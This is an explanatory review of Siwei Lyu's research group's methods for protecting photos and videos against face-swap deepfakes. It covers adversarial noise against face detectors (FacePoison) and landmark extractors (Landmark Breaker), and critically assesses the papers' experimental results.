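# Siwei Lyu's work on protecting photos and videos against face-swap deepfakes

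## How a face swap is made, and why Lyu wanted to protect photos beforehand

A face-swap deepfake is a video or image in which software has put a synthetic version of one person's face onto another person's head, while keeping the second person's expression and head position. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit account that began posting pornographic videos of this kind in late 2017. It now also covers cloned voices, generated images and fully synthetic video. Most technical work against deepfakes concerns detection, in which a program estimates whether a suspicious file is fake. A proactive defence instead protects the photos and videos that a forger would use to make the fake. It alters them slightly before their owner posts them, so that face-swap software fails on them but people notice little or no change.

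Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, is better known for detecting deepfakes than for protecting photos beforehand. News agencies send him suspicious images to check, as Dinki (2023) describes in *Journalists turn to AI expert Lyu to spot deepfakes*. He works on protection with others, and Yuezun Li, a former postdoc of his now at Ocean University of China, led much of that work.

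In a face swap, the source person (some papers say "donor") is the one whose face ends up in the fake, and is usually its victim. The target footage is the existing video or image that receives the face.

### From posted photos to a finished fake

The classic face-swap method, used in free programs such as FaceSwap, trains a new model for each pair of people. *Landmark Breaker* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *DeepFake the menace* (Lyu, 2024) together describe the steps.

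1. **Collect.** The forger downloads photos and videos of the source person and of the person in the target footage.
2. **Detect.** A face detector finds the faces in every image and draws a box around each.
3. **Extract landmarks.** A second program, the landmark extractor, locates points such as the eye corners, the tip of the nose and the jaw line.
4. **Align and crop.** The software rotates, shifts and resizes each face until its landmarks match a standard layout, then cuts it out. The resulting crops are the face set.
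5. **Train.** An encoder network compresses each face into a short code, and a decoder network rebuilds the face from the code. The two people share one encoder but have a decoder each. Training reduces the difference between each face and its reconstruction. Because the encoder has to serve both people, it comes to capture what their faces have in common, such as expression and head pose. Each decoder stores the looks of one individual.
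6. **Synthesize.** The forger repeats steps 2 to 4 on each frame of the target footage, runs the aligned face through the encoder, and passes the code to the source person's decoder. The output is the source person's face with the expression from the footage.
7. **Warp back and blend.** The software reverses the alignment, places the new face in the frame and smooths the edge with a mask drawn from the landmarks.

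The source person's photos are used only in the first five steps. After that, they affect the result only through the decoder, and only the target footage passes through the detector and the landmark extractor. Someone who spoils their own photos can therefore damage the training of such a model, but cannot interfere with the synthesis itself.

Newer models such as SimSwap and InfoSwap come already trained and take one photo of the source person along with the target footage, so that photo is used when the fake is generated. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested both older and newer models in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, which extends an earlier conference paper on a defence called FacePoison.

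| Images | Model trained for one pair of people | Ready-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Source person's photos | Training | Synthesis |
| Target footage | Training and synthesis | Synthesis |

A defence protects different people depending on whether it alters the source image or the target image. *ID-Eraser* (2026), a paper from outside Lyu's group, criticizes an earlier method that perturbs the target face, because the method may ruin one swap but an attacker can still put the source person's face into other footage. *NullSwap* (2025) likewise observes that researchers have rarely discussed protecting the source image, even though it belongs to the actual victim. A good result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two images the researchers altered.

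### Noise computed to mislead a network

The alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels, computed to make a neural network err. A network turns pixel values into an answer by a long chain of arithmetic. Anyone who has the network can run that chain backwards and work out, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would make the answer worse. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel one small step in the harmful direction:

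x_adv = x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y the correct answer, L the network's error, and α the size of the step. The gradient, ∇ₓL, lists how much each pixel influences the error, and "sign" keeps only whether each influence is positive or negative. No pixel may move more than ε from its original value. Stronger versions take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

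Zhu and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Attacks on general image classifiers commonly allow 16, but people quickly notice when a face looks odd. Random noise of similar strength barely affects a face detector. The harm depends on the pattern of the changes, so software has to compute that pattern for each picture.

The defender has to compute the noise on a particular network, and the forger may use a different one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) distinguish three situations in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, an earlier paper with the same main title. In the white-box setting, the defender knows the network's structure and all its internal numbers. In the gray-box setting, the defender knows the basic architecture but not the numbers, as when someone has retrained a standard detector on other data. In the black-box setting, the defender knows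 only that the detector is some kind of deep neural network. A person posting a holiday photo is usually in the black-box setting and has to hope that noise computed for one network also disrupts another, which is called transfer. White-box results therefore show what is possible when the defender guesses the forger's software correctly.

The group uses structural similarity (SSIM) to score how alike two images look. Identical images score 1, or 100 percent. The score should be high between the original photo and the protected one, because the owner wants a photo that still looks right. It should be low between a fake made from clean images and one made from protected images, because the defence is supposed to spoil the fake. SSIM does not measure whether a viewer would still recognize the victim, so a fake with a low score can still humiliate that person.

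### The argument for acting early

Li and colleagues argue that online media spread so fast and so far that even the best forensic tools work "postmortem", after a fake has already spread. The papers do not measure the delay, but the premise is plausible. Lyu adds in *DeepFake the menace* that late exposure can backfire. He cites research in which labeling a video as a deepfake made people curious to watch it, which spread it further.

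Detection also works only after a fake has been made. A platform that scanned every upload could in principle still stop a fake before anyone saw it, so the case for protecting photos beforehand partly depends on how often detectors are wrong. Lyu reports that the best program in the 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition, was about 85 percent accurate on synthesized data but 65 percent accurate on the test set.

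The forger also needs a lot of data. Li and colleagues say a useful face set has thousands of high-resolution faces in varied poses, expressions and lighting. Cropping that many by hand is tedious, so forgers rely on automatic face detection. If the detector misses real faces and returns patches of wall or clothing instead, the forger has to clean up the face set or train on bad data.

In *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, written testimony for a hearing of a US House subcommittee, Lyu (2019) said that a determined forger could select the face in every frame manually, but that a 60-second video at 25 frames per second would need 1,500 selections. At 60 frames per second, the number more than doubles. The estimate assumes that the forger has no other detector that still works and no shortcut for following a face from one frame to the next, so it is best read as the effort required by the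 most laborious way round the defence.

Face swaps also no longer always require thousands of faces. Models trained on one pair of people still do, but a ready-trained model needs only a usable picture of the source person, and drawing a box around the face by hand takes seconds. Noise can still break an automated pipeline that handles many victims, but it adds little work for someone with a grudge and a single photo.

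In his 2024 paper, Lyu sketches a curve that relates the cost of making a deepfake to the time an unsuspecting viewer needs to spot it. Detection tools and public education shorten that time, while obstruction raises the cost. Lyu states that the curve is hypothetical and not based on data.

Zhu and colleagues call their framework "not a replacement but a complement" to detection. They concede that forensic strategies are likely to be broken once they are public, but argue that even a broken one makes forgery harder and slower. That seems reasonable where breaking the defence takes skill or time. The argument is weaker if somebody builds the countermeasure into the face-swap program, since every later user can then defeat the defence without extra effort.

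In a 2019 article for The Conversation, Lyu described deepfake detection as an arms race in which forgers keep improving and researchers try to stay slightly ahead. He argued that spoiling the training data would help the researchers, because a model trained on fewer real faces and more false ones produces more flawed fakes, which are easier to detect. His group later tested whether spoiled data makes the fakes worse. The claim that worse fakes are easier to detect is still mostly an inference, because the FacePoison experiments measured the fakes' visual quality but not whether deepfake detectors caught more of them.

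### What a user can and cannot control

The same article suggests that websites could offer this protection to ordinary users when they upload a picture. The site would ask whether they want to protect the faces in it against use in deepfakes, and add the noise if they agreed. Zhu and colleagues keep this option open and also suggest a standalone tool that people could run on their own pictures before posting.

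Their paper also sets out a threat model, a statement of what the defender and the attacker can each do. Users can process their own photos before uploading them, but once a photo is online, they have little control over where it goes or who collects it. They cannot see or influence the training of the face-swap model, and may not know its architecture. They also cannot intervene when the forger makes the fake, because the input then is footage of somebody else. Within these limits, the goal is to make face detectors fail on the user's photos while keeping the photos normal-looking.

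Zhu and colleagues present this as a minimal requirement that anyone could meet in practice. It is easy for the user, but it leaves many photos unprotected, including those the person posted years ago and those that friends, employers or newspapers publish. A politician or an actor, who appears in a lot of other people's footage, gains much less than someone who has posted few pictures and starts protecting them now.

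Zhu and colleagues tested pre-trained models twice, once with a spoiled source image and clean target footage, and once with a clean source image and spoiled target footage. Only the first test matches what a would-be victim can do. The second test applies to a different kind of protection, in which whoever publishes a video makes it harder to put other people's faces into it.

*Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025), by another group, accepts the argument for protecting photos beforehand but warns that the protection often weakens when a platform or an attacker compresses, resizes or recolors the image after it is posted.

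### Lyu's public position from 2019 to 2026

In his 2019 testimony, Lyu asked for both better forensic detection and ways to make it harder to train deepfakes on online videos. He said the adversarial noise was imperceptible and that people could insert it before uploading. He also said that no single detection method would be a silver bullet.

The US National Science Foundation later funded the second strand through a project called "Combating AI Synthesized Media Beyond Detection", which ran from 2022 to 2025. Lyu's CV (2026) lists the grant at $616,000. The University at Buffalo's summary of the grant, *Combating AI Synthesized Media Beyond Detection*, distinguishes two approaches that both take effect before a fake exists. An active approach allows the deepfake to be made. One example, from Lyu's 2024 paper, is planting invisible traces in images that might be used for training, so that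 investigators can later recover the traces from the fake as proof. A proactive approach is meant to disrupt training or generation.

In *Wrestling with the deepfakes*, a commercial profile of his research, Lyu (2024) still argued that proactive measures, such as disrupting the training process, were necessary to protect users. *DeepFake the menace*, published the same month, lists "proactive obstruction" among the methods beyond detection and gives Landmark Breaker, the group's attack on landmark extractors, as the example.

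In his most recent account of how to defend against deepfakes, *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, which The Conversation first published in December 2025, Lyu (2026) predicts synthetic people who respond live in video calls. He expects the meaningful line of defence to shift from human judgment to protections built into infrastructure. By this he means cryptographically signed media, tools that follow the specifications of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (which sets industry standards for recording where a file came from), and forensic software such as his lab's Deepfake-o-Meter. He does not mention altering photos before posting them.

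The omission does not imply a retraction. The article is short and written for a general audience, and the journal version of the FacePoison paper, by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) with Lyu as the last author, came out in the November/December 2025 issue of an IEEE journal. But the change of emphasis fits the change in the threat. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work against techniques such as entire-face generation, which do not depend on finding and cropping a face first. Protection against face swaps also cannot stop much of what worries Lyu in 2026, including cloned voices and synthetic performers.

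## Hiding faces from face detectors

Lyu's group began with the face detector because every later step of a face swap depends on the boxes it draws. Li, Yang and colleagues described the first version of this defence in 2019. The noise they added to images was meant to make a detector miss real faces and report faces where there are none, such as in the background. Lyu called these false faces decoys when he described the method in The Conversation.

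### The 2019 attack

A neural face detector considers many candidate boxes and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. In this paper, a candidate counts as a detected face if its score is above 0.5. Li, Yang and colleagues first run the detector on the clean photo and treat the faces it finds as the real ones. They then class a candidate as a potential true detection if the area it shares with a real face's box is at least 30 percent of the area the two boxes cover together, and as a potential false detection otherwise.

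The noise, z, should lower the scores of the potential true detections (T) and raise those of the potential false ones (F):

maximize over z: Σ_{j in T} log(1 − c_j) + Σ_{j in F} log c_j, with ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε

Here c_j is the score of candidate j in the altered photo, and the condition on the right limits the overall strength of the noise. A real face with a score of 0.99 contributes log 0.01, or about −4.6, to the first sum. If the noise lowers the score to 0.10, the contribution rises to about −0.1. Raising the score of a patch of wall from 0.01 to 0.99 increases the second sum by a similar amount. Because a photo can have a great many false candidates, the second sum includes only those with the highest scores.

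The software calculates how each pixel affects this total, then adjusts the pixel values slightly to increase it. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, it changes influential pixels more than unimportant ones. Each adjustment can alter which candidates the detector evaluates, so the software runs the detector again after every round and sorts the new candidates. It stops after 200 rounds, or earlier if no real face is left to hide. This took an average of 4.69 seconds per image on the group's graphics card.

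### Measuring a spoiled face set

Researchers usually grade face detectors by average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses faces but hardly reacts to extra false ones. For a forger's training data, the false ones matter too. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore defined a new score, data utility quality:

data utility quality = (true detections − false detections) / real faces

A perfect detector scores 1, and there is no lower limit. In a set of photos with 100 real faces, a detector that finds 90 and reports 9 false ones scores (90 − 9) / 100 = 0.81. If noise makes it find only 10 real faces and report 499 false ones, it scores (10 − 499) / 100 = −4.89.

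The counts are invented, but the two scores are the paper's results for one detector before and after protection. The group tested the method on 909 images from WIDER, a public collection for testing face detectors, after leaving out faces that were very small, mostly covered or at unusual angles. The protected images had an average SSIM of 0.98 with the originals. Protection lowered three other detectors' scores even further, to between −7.98 and −19.18. Random noise left the first detector's score at 0.81.

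A very negative score can make the defense look more effective than it is. Hiding every real face would only bring the score down to zero, so only decoys can push it below zero. A detector that still found 90 of the 100 faces but added 579 false ones would also score −4.89, and a forger who removed the false ones would still have almost all the real faces. Some of that cleaning is probably easy to automate, for instance by keeping only the crops that a face recognition program matches to the victim. Real faces that the detector missed are harder to replace.

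The same detector's average precision fell from 99.7 to 4.2 percent, which suggests that the noise hid most of the real faces as well as adding decoys. The group also adapted an older attack on general object detectors to work on faces. That attack tries only to hide true detections, and it reduced data utility quality to −0.06.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested only the detectors and did not make any deepfakes, so the paper does not show how much a spoiled face set harms the finished fake.

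### FacePoison: attacking the features inside a detector

In *Face Poison* (2023), Li, Zhou and Lyu trained face-swap models on spoiled face sets. They presented their method, FacePoison, at a conference in Brisbane that July. In a December 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues revised the method, extended it to video and tested more face-swap models.

The 2019 attack targets the detector's final scores, while FacePoison targets its intermediate features, the grids of numbers that the network computes on the way from pixels to boxes. A detector's base network turns the picture into features, and its detection head turns the features into boxes and scores. Heads vary a lot, but most detectors use one of a few standard base networks, so an attack on the base network needs less adjustment for each detector. Zhu and colleagues also expect it to carry over better to other detectors, because final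 scores depend more on the design of the particular detector.

Features have no correct answer to compare with, so the software needs another way to decide which ones to disturb. It builds an importance map for each of three layers in the base network:

1. It runs the clean photo and the altered photo through the base network and measures how similar their features are in the last layer.
2. It works backwards from that similarity to an earlier layer and computes how strongly each feature there affects it. A feature with a large effect counts as important.
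3. It repeats the calculation 30 times with randomly chosen pixels blacked out, then averages the results. The averaging removes quirks that belong to one network.

Step 1 uses the similarity in place of the detector's training objective because that objective differs between detectors. Using it would require knowing in advance which type of detector the forger has.

The software then changes the photo to make this sum as small as possible:

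L = Σᵢ αᵢ (Mᵢ · hᵢ′)

Mᵢ is the importance map for layer i, hᵢ′ is the altered photo's features in that layer, and αᵢ is a weight that is largest for the deepest layer. A smaller sum means weaker responses from important features and stronger responses from unimportant ones. The software takes at most ten steps and keeps the change to each pixel value within the limit of 8.

Most of the attack's effect comes from the deepest layer. Zhu and colleagues found that attacking only that layer hurt the five detectors' performance almost as much as attacking all three layers. When the researchers attacked only the shallowest layer, two of the detectors, S3FD and DSFD, still worked almost perfectly.

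### Results on five known detectors

Zhu and colleagues use the F1 score instead of data utility quality. The F1 score combines recall, the share of real faces that the detector finds, with precision, the share of reported faces that are real. It ranges from 0 to 100 percent and is low if either recall or precision is low. The invented face sets above would score about 90 percent before protection and 3 percent after.

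On WIDER images, the five detectors scored between 94.0 and 98.7 percent on clean photos. FacePoison reduced their scores to between 0.3 and 5.0 percent. Each test used noise computed on the same detector being tested.

Those results come from the most elaborate variant, which also randomly changes the image's frequency content during the calculation. A plain step-by-step version did slightly better on average, with scores between 0.0 and 1.7 percent. The added techniques are meant to make the noise more robust, so they help little when the defender already knows the detector. In that case, a simple attack is enough to break these detectors.

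### Protecting videos with optical flow

Computing new noise for every frame of a video is slow. At the 2019 attack's average of 4.69 seconds per image, a one-minute clip at 25 frames per second would take about two hours.

VideoFacePoison computes the noise for one frame and moves it along with the picture. To do this, it uses optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the image shifts between frames. If a cheek moves three pixels to the left, the noise on it moves three pixels to the left too. These estimates can be wrong, so the software estimates the motion forwards and backwards in time and averages the two versions of the noise. After a certain number of frames, it computes fresh noise. Zhu and colleagues found this significantly faster than computing new noise for every frame.

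Using optical flow saves time but protects faces much less than computing noise for every frame. When Zhu and colleagues tested 30 videos of three people, optical flow gave an average F1 score of 34.5 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for per-frame noise. Copying the first frame's noise onto later frames, without following any motion, gave 39.9 percent, so optical flow improved the average by only about five points in these videos, where people moved little. On one detector, YOLO5Face, optical flow did much worse than copying (59.0 against 28.1 percent).

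A forger collecting faces from a video also does not need every frame. If a detector still found the face in a third of the frames, a one-minute clip would yield 500 crops, though many would look alike. Computing noise for every frame may be worth the wait for someone who rarely posts videos, but a platform with millions of uploads has more reason to accept weaker protection in exchange for speed.

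### Does a spoiled face set spoil the fake?

Zhu and colleagues tested eleven face-swap models. Four, including SimSwap, come already trained, and seven need training for each pair of people. The tests cover three situations: protecting the photo of the source person used to make the swap, protecting the target footage used to make the swap, and protecting photos in the training data.

The table compares them by detector. The SimSwap columns show averages over four deepfake datasets. The training column gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models on one dataset, Celeb-DF. A low SSIM means the noise changed the fake a lot.

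| Detector | F1 after protection | SimSwap, source photo protected (SSIM) | SimSwap, footage protected (SSIM) | Training photos protected (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 0.6% | 63.1% | 13.8% | 41.9–71.4% |
| YOLO5Face | 0.3% | 41.9% | 22.2% | 1.7–77.0% |
| PyramidBox | 0.4% | 72.5% | 31.0% | 70.6–80.9% |
| S3FD | 3.9% | 89.7% | 22.8% | 72.5–82.5% |
| DSFD | 5.0% | 78.1% | 27.0% | 56.7–87.1% |
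| Random noise, all detectors | 93.8–98.7% | 99.2–99.7% | 87.9–88.7% | 88.7–93.2% |

A would-be victim can protect their own photo, but with a pre-trained model this often has by far the weakest effect. With S3FD as the detector, protecting the source photo gives a SimSwap average of 89.7 percent (lower means more damage), compared with 99.2 percent for random noise. Protecting the footage instead gives 22.8 percent, compared with 88.3 percent for random noise. On one dataset, however, with YOLO5Face as the detector, protecting the source photo did slightly more damage than protecting the footage (24.6 against 28.9 percent).

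The high scores may understate the protection. The footage supplies the fake's pose, expression and lighting, so much of the picture can stay the same even if the model puts in the wrong face. If a fake made from a stranger's photo also scored about 90 percent, then 89.7 percent could mean that the victim's likeness was gone. Zhu and colleagues do not report that comparison, or a face recognition score that would show whether the fake still resembles the victim.

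The procedure also favors the defense. When the detector reported several boxes, the software picked one at random as the input face, and when it reported none, the software used a black image. Someone making a fake from a single photo would see the mistake and choose the right box or draw one.

When the target footage is protected, the model can't detect the face it is supposed to replace, so the swap fails. The seven models trained for particular pairs did just as badly as SimSwap, with SSIM scores between 11.0 and 41.9 percent, compared with at least 95.5 percent for random noise. These are the paper's strongest results, but the source person usually has no say in whether the target footage is protected.

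The test with protected training photos fits both the victim's position and the original idea of spoiling a forger's data. For each of the five detectors, Zhu and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on three pairs of people. They trained each combination once on clean photos, once with random noise and once with FacePoison, for a total of 315 training runs. They protected all the training photos of one person in each pair and left the other person's clean. They then gave the trained models correctly cropped faces and looked at the output.

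The SSIM scores range from 1.7 to 87.1 percent. The near-zero scores all involve YOLO5Face. The noise disrupted this detector so much that it detected no faces, so the software put black squares into the training set and the models learned to produce black squares. A real forger would notice the lack of faces long before training finished and would probably try another detector. The near-zero scores are better read as a failure to collect any faces than as ruined deepfakes. The black squares also do not explain why two of the seven models scored 70.4 and 77.0 percent with YOLO5Face.

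At the other end, six of the seven models trained with DSFD scored only about five to seven points lower with FacePoison than with random noise, even though FacePoison had reduced DSFD's F1 score on WIDER to 5.0 percent. A detector can therefore fail almost completely on a test collection without the fake being badly damaged.

The scores also depend on the dataset. With PyramidBox, the seven models scored between 70.6 and 80.9 percent on Celeb-DF but between 32.7 and 58.8 percent on FaceForensics++. Scores varied less within Celeb-DF. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test for one model with three more groups of people, it scored between 71.8 and 74.8 percent, close to the original 75.7. The earlier experiments by Li, Zhou and Lyu also point to moderate damage. When the noise matched the detector, their models scored between 60.7 and 83.5 percent, compared with 90.2 to 93.0 percent for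 random noise.

*Boosting Active Defense Persistence* (2025) also disrupts face detection, in this case to stop forgers from retraining their models to resist protective noise.

### When only some photos are protected

All of these training results are for cases where every training photo of the person is protected. Zhu and colleagues also varied the share, and with 20 percent of the training faces poisoned, SSIM stayed at around 90 percent. Random noise alone gave about the same score, so the poisoning had little or no measurable effect. They cite the result as a sign that the defence does not need to reach every face, but it supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

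The 2023 paper makes the same argument with a different example, in which SSIM was "still under 90%" when 80 percent of the faces were poisoned. This drop from the random-noise scores is also modest, and it required four protected faces for every clean one.

Protecting new photos helps less when someone already has many unprotected ones online. If a person has 1,000 usable old photos and protects the next 250, only 20 percent of the total are protected. Reaching 80 percent would take 4,000 protected photos, assuming one face in each. A forger who notices the problem can also train only on the old photos.

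## Landmark Breaker: spoiling the alignment of the face

After the detector finds a face, the software uses the landmark extractor to align it. Sun and colleagues attacked this step in 2020 with Landmark Breaker, which adds noise that makes the extractor misplace the landmarks. They describe their work as the first study of how easily such noise disrupts landmark extractors.

### Why misplaced landmarks matter

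If the extractor puts the eye corners near the mouth and the jaw line across the forehead, the software may produce a crop that is tilted, much too small or centered on an ear. The face-swap network was trained on crops with the eyes, nose and mouth in fixed places, so it is unlikely to produce a good face from a crop like this.

The damage continues after synthesis, because the software puts the new face back on the same badly framed patch and draws the blending mask from the same wrong landmarks. The software that made Celeb-DF, the group's own deepfake collection, also smooths the landmarks' movement from frame to frame so that the fake face flickers less. Li, Sun and colleagues (2022) mention this in *Toward the Creation and Obstruction of DeepFakes*, a book chapter on Landmark Breaker and Celeb-DF.

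The alignment uses all the landmarks, so displacing only a few has little effect. The noise has to displace many at once. Sun and colleagues consider this harder than fooling an image classifier, where the noise only has to change one label.

### Moving the peak of a heat-map

Most recent neural extractors work in two stages. The network first produces a heat-map for each landmark, a grid of numbers showing how likely the landmark is to be at each spot. The software then places the landmark at the spot with the highest number. Yang and Kikuchi used 68 landmarks and 64-by-64 grids in a later attack of the same kind (*Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Landmark Perturbations*), which amounts to about 279,000 numbers per face.

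Landmark Breaker tries to make the heat-maps of the altered image as unlike the original ones as possible. It does this by minimizing the following sum:

L = Σᵢ (hᵢ · ĥᵢ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖ĥᵢ‖), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Here hᵢ is the heat-map for landmark i in the clean image, written as one long list of numbers, and ĥᵢ is the same landmark's heat-map in the altered image. Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two heat-maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap at all.

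Suppose a heat-map has only four cells and is (0, 1, 0, 0) for the clean image, so the landmark is in the second cell. Noise changes it to (0, 0.2, 0.9, 0). The cosine similarity with the clean heat-map falls from 1 to 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.9²), or about 0.22, and the peak moves to the third cell.

Dimming the heat-map would not lower the similarity. The values (0, 0.1, 0, 0) still score 1 against the original, as they should, because the peak has not moved. But the sum is only an indirect measure of how far a landmark moves. A peak that jumps two places, as in (0, 0.2, 0, 0.9), also scores 0.22, and the values (0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5) lower the similarity to about 0.65 even though the peak stays where it was. The researchers therefore had to measure the landmarks' positions separately.

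The calculation needs no hand-marked landmarks because it uses the landmarks the extractor finds in the clean image as its reference. A user could therefore run it on any photo of a face.

### Computing the noise

The software lowers the sum in small steps, using a variant of the fast gradient sign method with momentum:

mₜ₊₁ = λ · mₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

Iₜ₊₁ = clip(Iₜ − α · sign(mₜ₊₁))

Iₜ is the image after t rounds, and mₜ is a running total of the gradients so far. Sun and colleagues set the step size α to 1, the momentum factor λ to 0.5 and the pixel limit ε to 15 on the scale of 0 to 255. The procedure is as follows:

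1. Run the extractor on the clean image and store its heat-maps.
2. Run it on the current version of the image and compute L.
3. Work backwards through the network to find how much each pixel affects L. Divide these values by the sum of their sizes, so that a round with large gradients does not outweigh the others.
4. Add the result to half of the previous running total.
5. Raise or lower each pixel value by 1, whichever the running total indicates will reduce L, and keep it between 0 and 255.
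6. Repeat from step 2 for at most 20 rounds, or until the change reaches the limit of 15.

Momentum keeps the changes from reversing direction too easily. The latest gradient counts fully, the one before it counts half, the one before that a quarter, and so on. So if several rounds have raised a pixel's value, it will usually keep rising even if one round's gradient points weakly the other way.

Sun and colleagues tried between 14 and 28 rounds and found that the results leveled off after about 17, because the noise had reached its limit. With a step size of 1, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit of 15 after 15 rounds. When they increased the step size from 0.5 to 1.5, the landmark errors first rose and then fell. Twenty steps of 0.5 can move a pixel by at most 10, while larger steps follow the gradient less precisely and leave more visible noise.

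### Landmark errors on three extractors

The group tested Landmark Breaker on Celeb-DF, which contains YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities and deepfakes made from them. They chose six people and 36 videos at random and protected 600 key frames, since neighboring frames look alike. They used three neural extractors, FAN, HRNet and AVS-SAN. FAN normally stacks several copies of one network structure, but the group used a single copy for simplicity, so the test does not cover the full version of FAN.

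Sun and colleagues measured the landmark errors with the normalized mean error, which is the average distance between the landmarks and their correct positions, divided by the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. If those corners are 100 pixels apart, an error of 0.03 means that the landmarks are off by 3 pixels on average, and an error of 0.87 means that they are off by 87 pixels.

The table shows the results when the group computed the noise on the same extractor that the face-swap software used. It also includes two simpler attacks, one that takes the same small steps without momentum and one that takes a single step.

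| Measure | FAN | HRNet | AVS-SAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark error, clean frame | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Landmark error, Landmark Breaker | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Landmark error, without momentum | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Landmark error, single step | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| SSIM of protected frame, Landmark Breaker | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SSIM of protected frame, without momentum | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
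| SSIM of protected frame, single step | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SSIM of fake, Landmark Breaker | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| SSIM of fake, without momentum | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SSIM of fake, single step | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Celeb-DF has no hand-marked landmarks, so the group treated HRNet's output as correct, which guaranteed HRNet a perfect score on clean frames. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, because AVS-SAN's 0.09, for example, may partly reflect HRNet's mistakes. The large errors are much safer to interpret, since even landmarks that were off by several pixels could not account for an average shift of 87.

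The single-step attack did so badly that its results provide little evidence about the effect of momentum. Before the first change, the altered image and the clean one are identical, so every cosine similarity is at its maximum, where the gradient is zero apart from rounding errors. A single step is therefore close to random noise, which would explain why it damaged the frames badly but hardly moved the landmarks. The attacks with many steps have this problem only in the first step.

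### How much damage comes from the landmarks?

The SSIM scores of the fakes are harder to interpret than the landmark errors, because noise in the footage can spoil a fake without any misalignment. For instance, some of the noise can remain visible around the new face. The single-step attack left the landmarks almost in place, yet its fakes scored between 0.69 and 0.73, nearly as low as Landmark Breaker's.

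A fairer comparison uses noise of Landmark Breaker's usual strength that fails to move the landmarks. The experiments include such cases because noise computed on one extractor hardly affected the other two. In those cases, the landmark errors were at most 0.09 and the fakes scored between 0.87 and 0.89. When the noise matched the extractor, the fakes scored between 0.67 and 0.69. The noise by itself seems to account for a drop of about 0.12 from a perfect score and the misplaced landmarks for about another 0.2, which is good evidence that spoiling the alignment damages the fake.

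It is less clear how bad a fake with a score of 0.68 looks. As a rough yardstick, the 2022 chapter compares the heads in Celeb-DF's deepfakes with those in the original frames and reports an average SSIM of 0.92, so replacing one celebrity's face with another's lowered the score by only 0.08. Li and his coauthors caution that the absolute values may not be meaningful, since both poor image quality and a change of identity lower the score.

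By that standard, a fall to 0.68 is large and probably means visible distortion, though the victim may still be recognizable. Yang and Kikuchi acknowledge that in their own tests they did not define a successful defence or ask people to judge the fakes.

### Making the noise less visible

Landmark Breaker changes the protected frames a lot. Its limit of 15 is almost twice FacePoison's limit of 8, and its frames have an SSIM of about 0.8, well below the 0.98 the group reported for its 2019 attack on face detectors. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because SSIM was measured in the Landmark Breaker experiments only around the face, where people are most likely to notice noise.

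The version without momentum looks like the better compromise for an image that won't be compressed later. It made the protected frames look more natural, raising their SSIM by 0.07 to 0.10, while the fakes' SSIM rose by only 0.03 to 0.04. The landmark errors were almost the same for both versions. Sun and colleagues prefer the version with momentum, which damages the fakes slightly more and survives compression better.

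The group returned to the problem in *LandmarkBreaker* (2024), a journal article that introduces LandmarkBreaker++, which uses gradient clipping and a face mask to make the noise less noticeable. Gradient clipping generally means capping extreme gradient values, and a face mask would confine the noise to the face area. Leaving the background untouched should weaken the protection only slightly, since the landmarks are all on the face. But the mask would not help much with noise on smooth skin, which is probably the harder problem.

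Yang and Kikuchi's results suggest that a lower limit could also work. They used the same cosine similarity but computed the noise on FAN and HRNet together, over 60 rounds. With a limit of 5, they measured average landmark errors of 0.77 on FAN and 0.43 on HRNet. The HRNet error is about half of Landmark Breaker's but still large, equal to an average miss of 43 pixels on a face whose outer eye corners are 100 pixels apart. The two experiments used different images, so the comparison is only approximate.

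Part of their improvement came from attacking the landmarks in stages. The software spends ten rounds each on the jaw line, eyebrows, nose, eyes and mouth, in that order, and then ten on the whole face. Yang and Kikuchi reasoned that attacking all the landmarks together averages out the gradients and weakens the noise. Switching between regions raised the error from 0.71 to 0.77 on FAN and from 0.39 to 0.43 on HRNet. Even with a limit of 3, though, they could see that the protected images looked worse than the originals.

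### Whose images did the experiment protect?

The 600 protected frames came from target footage. Sun and colleagues added noise to videos of a celebrity and then used face-swap models to put someone else's face on that celebrity. The experiment therefore tests protection for whoever publishes a video, not for the person whose face is swapped in.

A forger who wants to fake a statement by a politician can also film an actor saying it and use that clean recording as the target. The noise in the politician's protected photos and videos would then matter only if it had harmed the model's training.

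The group argued that Landmark Breaker would disrupt the training of face-swap models, since misplaced landmarks should produce badly aligned training data. *Obstructing DeepFakes by Disrupting Face Detection and Facial Landmarks Extraction* (2021), a book chapter covering the group's attacks on face detectors and landmark extractors, describes the aim as "sabotaging would-be training data". But the 2020 experiment used models that the group had already trained, so it did not measure the effect on training.

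The argument is plausible, but the damage could be smaller than in the test on target footage, because the forger can discard bad crops during training but needs a good result from every frame during synthesis, including the protected ones. A program could flag many of the bad crops by checking whether the eyes are above the mouth and the jaw line is below it.

The forger could also switch to an older kind of extractor. The free software library Dlib includes one that uses regression trees, a simpler form of machine learning. This extractor does not produce the heat-maps that Landmark Breaker needs to compute its noise. Sun and colleagues concentrated on neural extractors because they are more accurate, but a forger with plenty of clear, front-facing photos may not need the extra accuracy.

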